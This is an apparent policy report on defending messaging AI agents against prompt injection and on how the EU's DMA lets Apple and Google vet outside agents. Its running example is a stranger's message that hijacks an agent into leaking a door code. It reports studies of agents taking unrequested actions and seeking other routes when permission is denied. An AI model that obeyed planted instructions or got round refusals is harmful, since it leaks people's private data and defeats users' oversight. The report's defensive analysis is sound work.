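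Some newer defences have still been shown to work only against fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks rarely succeeded against some defences in fixed tests, but succeeded up to 50% of the time on a small model once attackers adapted. *RAISED* (2026), a training method from October, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. The paper also tested an automated adaptive attacker, which mostly failed to find any successful attacks to learn from, and it sensibly does not treat that failure as evidence of safety.

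A check in ordinary code can be more robust than one that relies on a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used application code to check the model's answers before delivering them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so the code could be written to look for them. Software might recognise a bank's login code by its format, but it cannot identify 4471 as the code to someone's door.

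Filters can stop most fixed attacks with little loss of usefulness. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel apps. With the model Qwen3-max, the PromptArmor filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 21.2% to 0.8%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 66.3% to 63.2%. A filter is therefore worth having against mass-produced attacks, as long as it isn't the only protection.

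### Asking the user first

A confirmation prompt lets Ana stop the stranger's attack just before the agent sends the code, but only if she reads the prompt.

Many people approve dangerous actions when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and saw one clearly dangerous command per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

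Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with that classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so real users may be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to explain away.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports better, though not reassuring, results for everyday tasks. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, even though there was no attacker. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, but 12 of them let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

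Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested activity they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for those who decided on everything. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

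Approval prompts offer less protection when they are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing.

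A user's refusal may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when denied permission. Every tool that can contact other people therefore needs the same permission check.

People seem to judge better when they understand what they are being asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A sensible prompt for a messaging agent would appear when the agent is about to write to someone new or move text from one chat to another, and would show the recipient's name and the whole message. That would interrupt the stranger's attack without asking Ana to approve every reply to Ben.

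Approval prompts take time, and an agent that waits for an answer can't finish a job while its user is asleep. In Yan's study, 18 decisions took about 142 seconds, or eight seconds each. Automated review avoids this delay, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded with the review on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, and the attackers had tuned their messages on an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the review would stop an attacker who adapts to its classifier.

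### Taking away one of the dangerous conditions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may do at most two of these: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three must either be supervised, for example through a person's approval, or start a new session with an empty context.

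Ana's acting agent does all three, so under this rule it can't run unsupervised. Its maker could remove A by letting it read only messages from people Ana trusts, B by keeping it out of her other chats, or C by having her send the replies herself.

WABetaInfo reported that WhatsApp's test of personal agents confines each agent to its own chat. This removes most of B on WhatsApp's side and protects Ben even if the agent's maker is careless or dishonest. It also makes the agent much less useful, because Ana has to find Ben's message and paste it in herself, and by then she has probably read the answer.

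Less drastic limits keep more of the agent's value:

- **Replies to known contacts only.** The agent could answer Ben but not the stranger. It could still send the code to the wrong contact, or to a group that includes someone hostile.
- **No link previews, and no links that the agent writes itself.** This closes a quiet way out for data. Meta suggests letting an agent open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. Ana's agent could then open a link from a trusted source, but not one with a door code added to the end.
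- **One chat at a time.** An agent summarising the stranger's chat couldn't open Ben's in the same session. It also couldn't answer "What have I promised to do this week?", which requires all her chats at once.

The Rule of Two is meant to prevent the worst outcomes, and Meta acknowledges that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. The rule's wording also leaves a gap for messaging, because an agent with only A and C could still send Ben a false message in Ana's name. To prevent that, a developer would have to classify Ana's account as a sensitive system, and that classification seems right.

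Software can also set new limits for each request. A tool filter gives the agent only the tools that the task appears to need, so an agent asked for a summary gets no tool for sending messages. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, this cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 1.5%, but also the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 48.3%. The need for another tool often becomes clear only partway through a task.

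Progent checks every tool request against rules about the tool and its inputs, such as which recipients it may use. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the model that writes its rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it. Using Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds tools of this kind, warn that they tried only one hand-written adaptive attack on one weak model.

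### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model, which sees the user's request but no messages, writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from messages but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

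When Ana asks for a summary of her unread messages, the planner might write:

```
messages = read_unread_messages()
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", messages)
show_to_ana(summary)
```

The interpreter fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and passes them to the reader. The planted instruction may well mislead the reader, but the reader can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. The program contains no step that searches Ben's chat or sends a message, and nothing in the stranger's text can add one. The attack therefore fails even if the stranger's wording misleads the reader every time.

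A fixed program isn't enough when the task does involve sending. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find the childminder's number in her messages and send her the door code from Ben:

```
found = search_messages("childminder")
number = reader("Find the childminder's number", found)
code = reader("Find the door code", chat_with("Ben"))
send_message(number, code)
```

If the stranger has written "This is the childminder, here's my new number", the program runs as planned and sends the code to the stranger. To prevent this, CaMeL gives each value a label, called a capability, that records its sources and who may read it. Here the labels show that `number` came from an unknown sender's message and `code` came from Ben's chat. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. One suitable policy would allow a message only if the recipient came from Ana's request or her saved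 contacts, so the interpreter would either block this message or ask Ana about it.

#### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

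Other researchers have measured greater drawbacks. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, CaMeL cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, but ordinary task completion fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On the subset of tasks they timed, an agent using CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as an undefended one. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing system, though they tested each defence with the same model and attacks.

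How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model, because the planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss will probably keep shrinking as models improve, though 13 points is still a lot for a product that people use every day.

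Tasks that change partway through are the hardest for defended agents. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on such tasks and found that every defended agent based on GPT-4o completed far fewer of them than the undefended agent. Messaging tasks are often like this. If Ana says "Deal with whatever Ben needs", the planner can't write the steps without knowing what he needs. It can prepare branches, such as adding a calendar entry if Ben asks for a school run, and let his message determine which one runs. But an open-ended request would require the agent to take instructions from the message, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

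#### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents can be unsafe together even if each one uses CaMeL. Suppose Ana's messaging agent asks a separate taxi agent to "book a ride using these details" and includes text from a message. The taxi agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner reads any instruction hidden in that text. The researchers demonstrated a similar attack, in which an instruction planted in a database made a second agent email job applicants' details to an outsider.

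The multi-CaMeL version gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The planner receives only the instruction, while data travels as sealed values that only the running program can open. The interpreter rejects any instruction containing text that came from a tool. Across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. For the two strongest models, moving from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL reduced the share of professional tasks completed by less than one percentage point.

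CaMeL's score of zero is weak evidence for it, since GPT-5.5 also scored zero on these fixed attacks with no protection. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the attack being already known.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules written in formal logic. One rule, AG(send ⇒ recipient_trusted), requires that at every point on every path, the program sends a message only if the recipient comes from a trusted source. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the planner tries again. Ana's childminder request would fail this check before the agent opened any messages. The check is deliberately cautious, so it also blocks some safe plans.

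ToolFence, Li and colleagues' own system, gives up some separation for speed. A separate model first turns the user's request into narrow permissions, such as sending one message to Ben. The agent then works as usual, while ordinary software checks each action against those permissions. If the agent needs to do something they don't cover, another model decides whether the user's request justifies it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence also cut attack success to zero, while task completion fell by only two percentage points and the agent took 1.63 times as long. However, on a benchmark of attacks that take many steps, 29.4% still succeeded against ToolFence and 35.2% against CaMeL.

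#### What gets past a fixed plan

CaMeL doesn't stop the stranger from planting false information in Ana's summary, and Narisetty and colleagues note that its designers explicitly excluded such harms from its aims. The designers also showed that information can leak indirectly. If a program sends one message when a secret has a certain value and another when it doesn't, the recipient learns something about the secret without receiving it. And if Ana pastes the stranger's text into her own request, CaMeL treats it as part of her request.

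*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexibility makes it hard to give strong guarantees about how data flows. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet run an independent, standard test of CaMeL and similar systems against attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues did for filters and training. A fixed program is probably much harder to beat than a filter, but there is still little evidence for this.

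CaMeL is hard to justify for an own-chat agent, or for one that only writes summaries for Ana. It seems worth a few failed tasks for an agent that reads every chat and sends messages unattended. A developer could also use CaMeL's plan as the confirmation prompt. The planner writes the plan before the agent reads any messages, so Ana could approve "read unread messages, show summary" once, and the interpreter would restrict the agent to those steps.

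### Who can apply each defence

Only the agent's maker can build in CaMeL, ToolFence, filters, or prompts that the agent's own software shows, and Ana can't see whether it has done so properly. These defences protect her against strangers if the maker is honest and competent, but they don't protect Ben from the maker.

A messaging app or an operating system can enforce limits on an agent regardless of what its maker does. WhatsApp can confine an agent to one chat on its official interface, and a messaging app can turn off link previews. Apple or Google could let users share a single conversation, or show an operating-system prompt before an agent sends a message. None of these limits help when an agent uses an unofficial connector, which WhatsApp treats like any other linked device.

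How an agent accesses the messaging app also affects which defences are practical. CaMeL's planner needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which the app can supply if it offers functions for reading and sending messages. An agent that works through the screen has to see each screen before it knows where to tap, so a plan written in advance probably suits it poorly.

| Defence | What happens to the stranger's attack | Cost in usefulness | Who can apply it | Relies on the agent maker's good faith? |
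|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Usually fails, but a rehearsed message may work | Small | Maker of the AI model | Yes |
| Filters | Usually fails, but a rehearsed message may work | Small; blocks some genuine messages | Agent maker | Yes |
| Confirmation before sending | Fails if Ana reads the prompt | Her time; no unattended work | Agent maker, messaging app or operating system | Only if the agent's own software shows the prompt |
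| Read-only access | The agent can't reply; links may still leak data | Ana sends every reply | Agent maker, messaging app or operating system | Not if the app or system enforces it |
| Replies to known contacts only | The agent can't reply to the stranger | No help with new people | Agent maker or messaging app | Not if the app enforces it |
| No link previews | Closes one way out; a direct reply still works | Less convenient links | Messaging app | No |
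| One chat at a time | The agent can't reach Ben's message | No questions across chats | Agent maker, messaging app or operating system | Not if the app or system enforces it |
| Agent confined to its own chat | The notice never reaches the agent unless Ana pastes it in | Very high for a messaging assistant | Messaging app | No, for chats on that app |
| Rules for each tool request (Progent, ToolFence) | Software blocks the reply | From 2 to 18 points fewer tasks completed in the tests above; slower | Agent maker | Yes |
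| CaMeL | The plan has no step that sends anything; the summary may still mislead | From 7 to 23 points fewer tasks completed in the tests above; slower | Agent maker | Yes |

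## Who should decide which agents are let in?

No party is well placed to decide alone. Apple and Google know their own systems better than anyone, but they make assistants that compete with the agents they would be judging. Independent certifiers have less reason to favour one side, but they do not yet have criteria they could test reliably. The most promising arrangement is for an independent body to check the company behind each agent, and for the platform to enforce the same limits on every agent, including its own.

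### Siri AI and the EU

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and said the same day that it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blames the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA. Apple says it would have had to let any virtual assistant read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched, without the protections it considers essential.

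Apple said it had designed a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It proposed launching Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The Commission rejected this plan and all of Apple's other proposals.

The Commission describes the talks differently. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. Regnier objected that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Geo News (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that Apple asked for an exemption of 18 months or more but developed no concrete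 proposal that would comply with the DMA.

Apple and the Commission may be describing the same plan. If Siri AI had launched first and rivals had received equivalent access up to 18 months later, Apple could call that a gradual introduction and the Commission could call it an exemption. The Commission's worry about the delay is reasonable, because many people might settle on Siri AI before they could try anything comparable. It is harder to judge whether the intermediary itself would have complied. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary by the Apple blogger John Gruber, points out that Apple has published no technical details of it.

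The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter with Apple's Tim Cook in a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple still had no clear timetable on 18 August (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

Apple planned to offer Siri AI to EU users on the Mac, which the DMA's duties don't cover. OpenAI's plugin can already read a Mac user's whole message history through permissions that Apple provides. Both facts weaken Apple's safety argument somewhat. Apple could reply that it has always controlled the iPhone more tightly, but it evidently considers the risk from outside agents tolerable on the Mac.

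### How an intermediary would handle a request

Apple (2026) explained the idea more fully in May, when it responded to the draft version of the Android measures. It proposed a "trusted OS agent", which is presumably close to what it offered for the iPhone. If Ana's outside agent had to use one, a request might go like this:

1. Ana asks her agent when she has to fetch Leo.
2. The agent can't open her messages, so it passes the request to the intermediary, which is part of the operating system.
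3. The intermediary searches her messages and returns "Thursday at four", leaving out the door code.
4. If the agent then wants to send Ben a reply, the intermediary checks whether this fits what Ana asked for, and may ask her to confirm.

This would mean the agent's company receives less of what Ben wrote, and a stranger who hijacked the agent could do less damage. Apple adds that developers would have less work, because the intermediary would turn an assistant's plain-language requests into reliable actions on the phone.

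However, Apple calls the intermediary "AI-native", which suggests that a language model would do some of the checking. That model might read the stranger's fake delivery notice while searching Ana's messages, and the instruction planted in it could mislead the model too. Ordinary software, which designs such as CaMeL use for the final check, would be more reliable.

Apple would also decide which requests the intermediary could handle, so a rival could not offer anything Apple did not support. Apple promises other assistants equivalent screen space and equivalent ways for users to start them. A fairer arrangement would also send Siri AI's requests through the same checks as its rivals' requests. Any limit that was too strict would then affect Apple's assistant too, which would give Apple a reason to fix it.

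### Apple's and Google's case for control

Apple's response criticizes the draft measures for relying on user consent. It cites a survey of 205 people who granted permissions to AI agents, in which 90% gave an agent more access than it needed. When the agent wrongly said it needed certain data, 78.2% of users believed it and agreed. Apple argues that a consent screen only shifts the blame to the person who tapped "Allow" and doesn't stop a malicious app from recording a private conversation.

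Apple's other main argument is that the operating system is the only layer that can limit every app at once, and that users and regulators blame its maker when something goes wrong. Apple fears that if an outside body did the vetting, no single party would have all the authority, incentive and knowledge needed to protect users.

App makers put data in a phone's shared database because the platform controls which apps can read it. Apple also predicts that they might stop sharing data altogether if that control disappeared. This is plausible for messaging, since Signal already blocks AI agents from reading its screen.

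Google raised similar objections after the Commission issued its final decision. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), senior members of Android's security team, note that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. These apps run in sandboxes, which keep each app apart from the rest of the phone. Phone makers give deeper access only to developers they have vetted.

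The best point in the Google paper concerns ambient data, the live stream from the screen, microphone and camera. The decision lets Google require certification for other sensitive features but not for this one. If Ana installed an uncertified agent and gave it this permission, it could capture Ben's message from the screen while she read it, though it could not search her stored chats. Ana would have to consent first, but Apple's survey evidence suggests that consent alone is a weak safeguard.

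Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that the Commission requires a way for users to bypass certification and let any app operate others through the screen. They warn that scammers would talk people into using it. If the bypass is easy, certification will mostly warn users about uncertified apps rather than block them. Without a bypass, though, people could not overrule a wrong refusal on their own phones.

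Twelve security specialists signed Google's post. Several work for firms that test or certify products, so they have relevant expertise but could also gain business from a strict scheme.

### Why rivals don't want a competitor to choose

A platform can harm a competing agent without rejecting it, by taking months to review the application or asking for another test while its own assistant gains users. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, argues that regulation must guarantee rivals access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own. Ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, which is too slow for this market.

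Platforms have used control over access against competitors before. In January 2013 Twitter launched a video app called Vine, which let people find their Facebook friends. Facebook cut off that feature the same day. Internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that Mark Zuckerberg approved the decision with the words "Yup, go for it."

A genuine safeguard can also favour the company that designs it. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over App Tracking Transparency, the prompt that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but found that Apple had burdened other companies' apps more than its own. The same could happen with agents if Ana had to confirm every message that ChatGPT sent for her but none that Siri sent.

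These cases show why outsiders need to check a company's safety reasons when that company also competes for the same users. Apple's and Google's warnings about agents may still be sincere. Researchers have demonstrated the attacks that both companies describe, some on Google's own assistant.

### The Android compromise

The Commission's final decision on Android gives Google some control over access but limits how Google may use that control. Google may require certification for five "restricted features", which let an agent search data that apps store on the phone, make suggestions based on what the user is doing, use other apps' functions, operate apps through the screen, and change system settings.

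The rules for admission come partly from the decision and partly from Google, which has to turn broad conditions into a working programme. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, quotes several of the conditions that a "Qualified AI assistant" may have to meet:

- The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously.
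- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection.
- Its maker must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have processes for monitoring how well the assistant resists them.

The condition about reasoning is odd as a safety measure because it might exclude agents that could be among the safest, such as one that can only add school runs to a calendar. The Commission provides a separate procedure for services that don't use AI, but a deliberately limited AI agent could fail to qualify for either procedure.

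Google's criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial requirements. An agent's maker can apply to Google or to an independent certifier. According to the European Commission, each assessment must finish within four weeks of the application.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft terms for consultation |
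| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | The restricted features must be available |

A company that applied on the first day should therefore have an answer by the end of May, two months before the features are due.

According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Kleidermacher and Liderman's complaint that certifiers could admit agents without any oversight by Google therefore seems overstated, though Google may not have to sign off each approval. A rival might reasonably object that Google appoints the body that reviews its decisions.

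Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant is engaging in practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer criticises the decision for not defining how strong this evidence must be, and notes that Google's automated abuse detection has a record of false alarms. Some power to suspend an assistant before the dispute is resolved is still necessary, because an attacker could send a working attack message to thousands of users in an hour. This power would be less open to abuse if each suspension expired after a few days unless an outside reviewer extended it.

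Outsiders will have trouble checking how Google runs the scheme. The draft measures would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. The final decision automatically requires one only for the final report on each feature, and the other reports will become public only if the Commission asks for publishable versions. Wolters Kluwer argues that rivals could have used those reports to spot problems with little effort, whereas the Commission now has to find the problems itself.

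Daring Fireball claims that the decision allows Google no checks on outside assistants, which overlooks the certification scheme. Its doubt that anyone will use the new access is more serious. It thinks the most likely outcome is that Google builds everything and no major assistant supports it, because the work would be useful only on Android in the EU. Apple built tools for rival browser engines to comply with the DMA, but no company has released a rival engine for the iPhone. Agents may turn out differently, since some people already risk their WhatsApp accounts to connect them.

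### Reasons a gatekeeper may give for a refusal

Article 6(7) of the DMA lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its operating system and features. Integrity roughly means that the system keeps working as it should and nobody tampers with it. Article 6(7) doesn't list users' security or privacy as separate grounds, but Article 7, on connections between messaging services, lists integrity, security and privacy. The DMA's rules on app stores also allow measures that help users protect their security.

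The Commission read the difference strictly in March 2025, when it specified how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. It found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access and had rejected them. Apple could not pick which companies benefited or turn others away merely because it didn't trust them. The Commission reasoned that trust is a subjective judgement that outsiders cannot verify.

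Sixteen months later, the Android decision let Google restrict five features to assistants that meet "privacy, security and integrity standards". Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction". It suggests the Commission probably sees agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. That would be a sensible reason to treat them differently, because a badly made watch might expose the notifications it receives, while a hijacked agent can search years of chats and write to everyone in them. However, the same wording of Article 6(7) applies in both cases, so Apple has good grounds to ask for a similar certification scheme on the iPhone.

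Some risks from agents fit the word "integrity" better than others. The word fits well when a stranger's message makes an agent change Ana's settings or operate her other apps, because the attacker is misusing the system's own features. But Ana's phone is working as designed if an honest company keeps Ben's door code for a year. An integrity rule can hardly prevent that, so Ben has to rely on data protection law.

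Wolters Kluwer also criticizes the new criteria for setting out no testable measures. The Commission can check fairly easily whether an interface gives ChatGPT the same permission as Gemini, but checking whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" requires somebody to decide what is adequate. The Commission itself warned in the earlier decision that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power".

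### What earlier vetting achieved

App stores show that review can block many bad products and still miss some. Google said that in 2024 it kept 2.36 million rule-breaking apps out of its Play store and banned 158,000 developer accounts. In early 2025, the security company Kaspersky found apps in both Google's and Apple's stores that searched users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. People had downloaded the infected Android apps more than 242,000 times. Kaspersky couldn't tell whether the developers had added the malicious code themselves or had unknowingly included someone else's.

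Reviewers can do little about bad products they are never asked to review. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, lets people share add-ons that give the agent new abilities, and at first almost anyone could publish there. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Most came with instructions to install another program first, which stole users' passwords and other data. OpenClaw responded by scanning add-ons for malware, but warned that a scan could miss a carefully hidden prompt injection.

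The closest precedent for vetting agents that read private messages is Google's scheme for Gmail. Since 2019, apps that read people's Gmail and send the data to their own servers have needed an outside security assessment every year. Google first estimated the cost at $15,000 to $75,000, which is a serious expense for a new company, though not for OpenAI. In 2019, the automation service IFTTT dropped most of its Gmail features instead of making the changes Google required.

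The assessments check ordinary security, such as whether a company encrypts stored data and controls who can see it. These checks are worthwhile, because a careless company could leak Ben's message without any clever attack. But they weren't designed to test whether an AI model will obey instructions in an email. It is also hard to know how many leaks they have prevented, since there is no record of leaks that didn't happen.

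Facebook's experience shows the risk of letting companies in and then losing track of the data. Until 2015, an app could also collect information about the friends of anyone who installed it. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz whose developer passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that the data could have covered up to 87 million people, more than 300 for every person who installed the quiz. Those friends were in much the same position as Ben, because someone they trusted had given a company access to information about them.

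Facebook's rules prohibited the developer from passing the data on, but Facebook had no technical way to enforce them once the data left its servers. When it learned of the transfer in 2015, it accepted written assurances that the companies involved had deleted the data. It investigated apps on a large scale only after the scandal broke in 2018, and then suspended tens of thousands. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for misleading users about control over their data.

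Facebook cut off Vine, a competitor, within hours. In the same period it failed to control the quiz, and it took years to deal with the developer, who was no threat to its business. One company's conduct isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to doubt that a platform's commercial interests will lead it to act against the most dangerous apps.

### Dishonest makers and honest agents

Vetting works best against problems that already exist at the time of review and leave evidence. A certifier can confirm who owns a company, read its contracts with AI providers, inspect its servers and check whether it deletes messages when it says it does. Identity checks also make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. Google has announced that it will require such checks for Android apps, starting in September 2026 in certain countries outside the EU. The Commission is considering whether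 Google's reasons for the requirement are justified.

Approval is less reliable after a product changes. In Invariant Labs' second WhatsApp attack, the harmless-looking connector changed its description after the user had approved it. An agent's maker can also replace the AI model, add a tool or sell the company. Ordinary app updates appear every few weeks, but reviewers who assess an agent once a year might not notice a change for months.

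A more basic limit is that even an honest company can make an agent that a stranger's message can fool. In the attack on Ana, the agent could send Ben's door code to the stranger even if its maker had done nothing wrong and its ownership, contracts and data storage were all in order. Google presumably reviews Gemini more thoroughly than any outside certifier would, but instructions planted in calendar invitations still hijacked it.

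Certification also doesn't cover agents that use other routes. A connector that links to WhatsApp as an extra device doesn't need Android's restricted features, and neither does OpenAI's plugin on the Mac. If certification becomes slow or expensive, some small developers will probably choose these less controlled routes, and their users will have less protection than before.

### What a hardening test would need

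"Adequately hardened" could become a measurable standard, because researchers already measure how often attacks succeed. Apple's response cites a public competition that calculated the share of attack attempts that succeeded against each AI model. But a fair certification test would need more than a single percentage.

The certifier would have to test the whole agent, with the tools and permissions it will have on a real phone. In Anthropic's testing, an older model answered some requests in place of the one under test and was easier to attack, so a certificate should cover every model that might handle a user's messages. The test should include texts from strangers, forwarded messages and group chats, and count an attack as successful if the agent leaks private data or sends something the user didn't want sent.

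The attackers in the test must be able to adapt to the agent, since Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score against familiar attacks proves little. The rules would have to state how many attempts an attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the agent. Part of the test should also stay secret and change regularly, or companies will train their models to pass it.

A clean result in a small test is very weak evidence that an agent is secure enough. Suppose no more than one attack in 1,000 may succeed. An agent that just misses this standard, with a failure rate of about 0.1%, would still withstand all 100 attacks in a test about 90% of the time, if the attacks are independent. To cut the chance of such an agent passing to 5%, the certifier needs about 3,000 attacks, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

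Requiring a perfect score in 3,000 attempts would create the opposite problem, rejecting agents that meet the standard. An agent with a failure rate of 0.05%, half what the standard allows, would still fail at least once in about 78% of such tests. A better test would use many more attempts and allow a small number of failures. It would also cover many different situations, because repeating one scenario mostly shows how the agent behaves in that scenario.

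An agent that refuses to do anything would pass any such test, so the certifier also has to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Google should have to publish Gemini's results on the same test, so that everyone can see whether Gemini meets the standard Google set for its competitors. Requiring outside agents only to match Gemini would be fair to rivals but might not protect anyone, so the test also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on Gemini's results.

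All of this is hard to do well in four weeks, and a new model may soon replace the certified one. A short automated test after each update would help. Certifiers could also give credit for protections that don't depend on the model. For example, they can inspect the code that stops an agent from writing to a new contact without approval, and the result remains valid if the maker changes the model but not that code.

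### Comparing the ways to admit agents

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback | Effect on a bad maker | Effect on a planted message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform reviews agents | It knows its system and can act quickly | It judges its own competitors | Keeps many out, but can miss later changes | Little, unless the review includes realistic attacks |
| Independent bodies certify agents | They have less reason to exclude rivals | They need testable criteria and may depend on whoever pays or appoints them | Much the same as platform review | Little, unless the test includes realistic attacks |
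| Anyone may enter, but makers pay for harm | No platform can shut out a rival | Victims may never learn who caused the harm | Deters established companies more than criminals | Gives makers a reason to add defences |
| Every agent uses the same intermediary | Limits apply even to an agent that fools a reviewer | The platform designs the limits, and agents can do less | Reduces the data the maker receives | Limits what a hijacked agent can do |

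The advantage of open access with liability is that nobody needs permission to compete. Insurers might also press agent makers to adopt better defences. But European liability law doesn't fit Ben's case well. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, which don't seem to include a stolen copy of a door code.

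Ben could instead seek compensation under the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. He would first have to discover that Ana used an agent, that it had leaked his message and which company was responsible. Most people in his position would never find all this out, so the threat of having to compensate them gives the agent's maker little incentive to prevent leaks.

Access could also depend on how much harm an agent might do. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposes open access at the level of ordinary apps but would require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system. Using a general security law would keep Google from writing the criteria for its competitors. But most of the Act's duties apply only from December 2027, four months after Android's features are due, and it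 lets the makers of most products assess themselves. It was also written for digital products in general, so it doesn't specify how well an agent must resist a planted message.

The same principle works better when applied to the three levels of access. An own-chat agent needs hardly any vetting, because it sees only what Ana chooses to send it. The maker of a reading agent should have to show what it does with other people's messages, which an independent certifier can check. An acting agent should also have to pass a hardening test and work within limits that the platform enforces, such as needing approval before it writes to someone new.

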